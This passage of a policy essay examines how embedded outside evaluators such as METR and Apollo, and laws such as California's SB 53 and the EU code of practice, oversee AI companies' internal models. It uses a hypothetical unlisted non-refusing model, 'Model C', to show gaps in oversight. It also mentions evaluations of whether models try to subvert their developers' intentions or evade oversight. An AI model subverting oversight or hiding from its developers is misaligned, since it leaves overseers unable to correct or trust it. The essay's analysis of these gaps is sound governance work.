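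Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, however, Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

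Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms, reached after some bargaining, are much better than those Jurkovic and colleagues had. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

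The terms give METR the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, who may not know about every model. In the invented case, the twelve users of Model C, the copy that does not refuse requests, could hide it from those assessors. If they did, METR's team would not know about it either. The team would be more likely to find it if it could search the storage and access records on its own, but Anthropic's published terms do not make clear whether it can.

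Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic picked METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic has set up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without permission.

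Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which it earlier named its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, a nonprofit that has raised commitments of about $71 million, fits that standard better.

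Bringing in outsiders also gives attackers more targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An information barrier separates METR's embedded team at Anthropic from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees.

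It is too early to judge what embedded evaluators will find there. McCandlish described the eleven-week investigation as separate from the programme, and Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before the programme existed. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes nothing from the embedded team.

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so they are aimed at the right place. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine four claims:

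- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Only the third claim depends directly on knowing about every use of every model, since a single unlisted model could make it false. Apollo will see only a selection of OpenAI's models in the first stage, so it could not confirm that claim for the whole company.

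Apollo will publish two reports, which must include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, one of the twelve users might tell Apollo about Model C. If OpenAI declined to confirm that the model existed and Apollo had no access to the storage records, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions.

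OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September. thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge of access like an employee's. He hoped the pilot would lead to that stronger arrangement.

Google has not gone as far in public. It took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no participant had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express, and Google signed the White House accord. But Google does not appear to have named an embedded evaluator. An outside group has therefore examined its internal use of AI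 agents in at least one period, but apparently has no continuing presence there that would let it notice a model created the following month.

### What the law demands

Five instruments bear on internal models or on the people who oversee them, and only some of them are in force.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Internal models | Internal oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must explain how they manage risk from internal use and send the state regular summaries | The company describes its own governance practices |
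| EU code of practice, safety chapter | In use; regulators have had powers to enforce the duties behind it since 2 August 2026 | Mainly models on the European market or on their way to it | A board committee or independent body, with adequate resources and information |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Depends on what auditors may examine | An independent audit every year |
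| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Depends on the controls each company adopts | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

None of the five appears to require a company to keep a complete model inventory.

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards a model's total, so a slightly retrained copy of a frontier model is also a frontier model. The law would cover Model C even though few people use it.

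A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover how the company reviews risks before using a frontier model extensively internally, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow these processes, but it can choose what form that governance takes. The law does not require an RSO or a committee, or require the people responsible to be independent of management.

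Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can therefore learn about internal models that the public never hears about. But if nobody has assessed Model C, the company can comply without mentioning it.

SB 53 may help more by protecting staff. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the people who use Model C to measure the danger from its parent. A developer may not use a contract or an internal rule to stop them from reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, to federal authorities, to someone with authority over them, or to a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Need-to-know rules therefore could not be used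 to block those reports.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Merely noticing that a model is missing from a list might not meet that standard. It is also unclear whether a member of OpenAI's SSC, who sits on the Foundation's board and manages nobody, counts as having authority over the employee. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly, which gives directors information that doesn't depend on a research team's briefing.

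**The European Union.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code of practice, which is one way to show that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. Of the five instruments, the code's safety chapter is the most specific about who should oversee risk. It assigns oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body. At least one executive must support and monitor risk management, and that person may not also be responsible for the core business that creates the risk, such as research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance that the system works.

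OpenAI's SSC fits the description of the oversight body well. If Jared Kaplan is still both Anthropic's RSO and its chief science officer, he could hardly be the executive responsible for monitoring, though Anthropic may have given that job to someone else. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council does not look like the independent body, because its known chairs are managers. Google could point to a committee of Alphabet's directors instead.

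The code also requires companies to give these people appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. An overseer could use that clause to argue for access to storage records. The argument would be strongest for a model that customers can use, or soon will, because the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research and development before release. A report to the EU's AI Office must describe how a model has been used, including to develop or evaluate other models, so it could reveal some internal use of a product. A company may not have to file such a report for a model it never releases.

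New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days. Incident reports do not reveal a model that has caused no incident. Illinois would add an annual outside audit, which could reveal an unlisted model only if the auditors started with records that management did not prepare.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed the White House accord, but no court can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic already have committees of directors that could fill the role it describes, but Google's four councils are not committees of this kind. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware protect its committee more firmly than the accord does.

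### A separate framework for the regulators

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, which gives the company a legal reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer and AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of being the first company to promise less for this reason. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Calvin complained that it is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's stricter rules about internal models are voluntary, and the framework a regulator would enforce contains no firm commitment about those models.

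Amodei replied to Calvin directly and at length. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei defended the compliance framework and the weaker commitments in version 3 of the policy by citing a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic's record should be judged as a whole. He cited its support for SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger, and its decision to hold back its Mythos models for several months until it had better safeguards against cyberattacks.

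The case for flexibility has some merit, because Anthropic revises the Responsible Scaling Policy often and a legal duty to follow an outdated rule could make safety worse. But Anthropic could commit itself to a few rules that are unlikely to go out of date, such as telling the RSO about every new model before staff use it. Amodei's record of costly decisions is evidence of his intentions, but it doesn't give a regulator or a worried employee a rule to cite.

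### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed wider legal duties for AI companies. It noted that California and New York law already require safety frameworks and published accounts of each model's capabilities and risks. Under the proposal, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. They would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system would rate evaluators and assign them, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. That would remove the main weakness of the present arrangements, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them.

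Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier AI in general. The speed limits would be hard to enforce without knowing about internal models, because the self-improvement would happen there. METR's figures for Anthropic illustrate that leaving out the newest unreleased models makes progress look slower than it is. A regulator enforcing the limits would therefore need its own way to check the list of models, and the auditing rules could include one.

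Calvin also criticised a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic, saying it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's June proposals would have let federal law displace state law only if it was at least as strict. By that standard, a federal law that replaced SB 53 would have to keep the regular summaries of risk from internal use. Without them, California would lose its only routine source of information about models that nobody outside the company can see.
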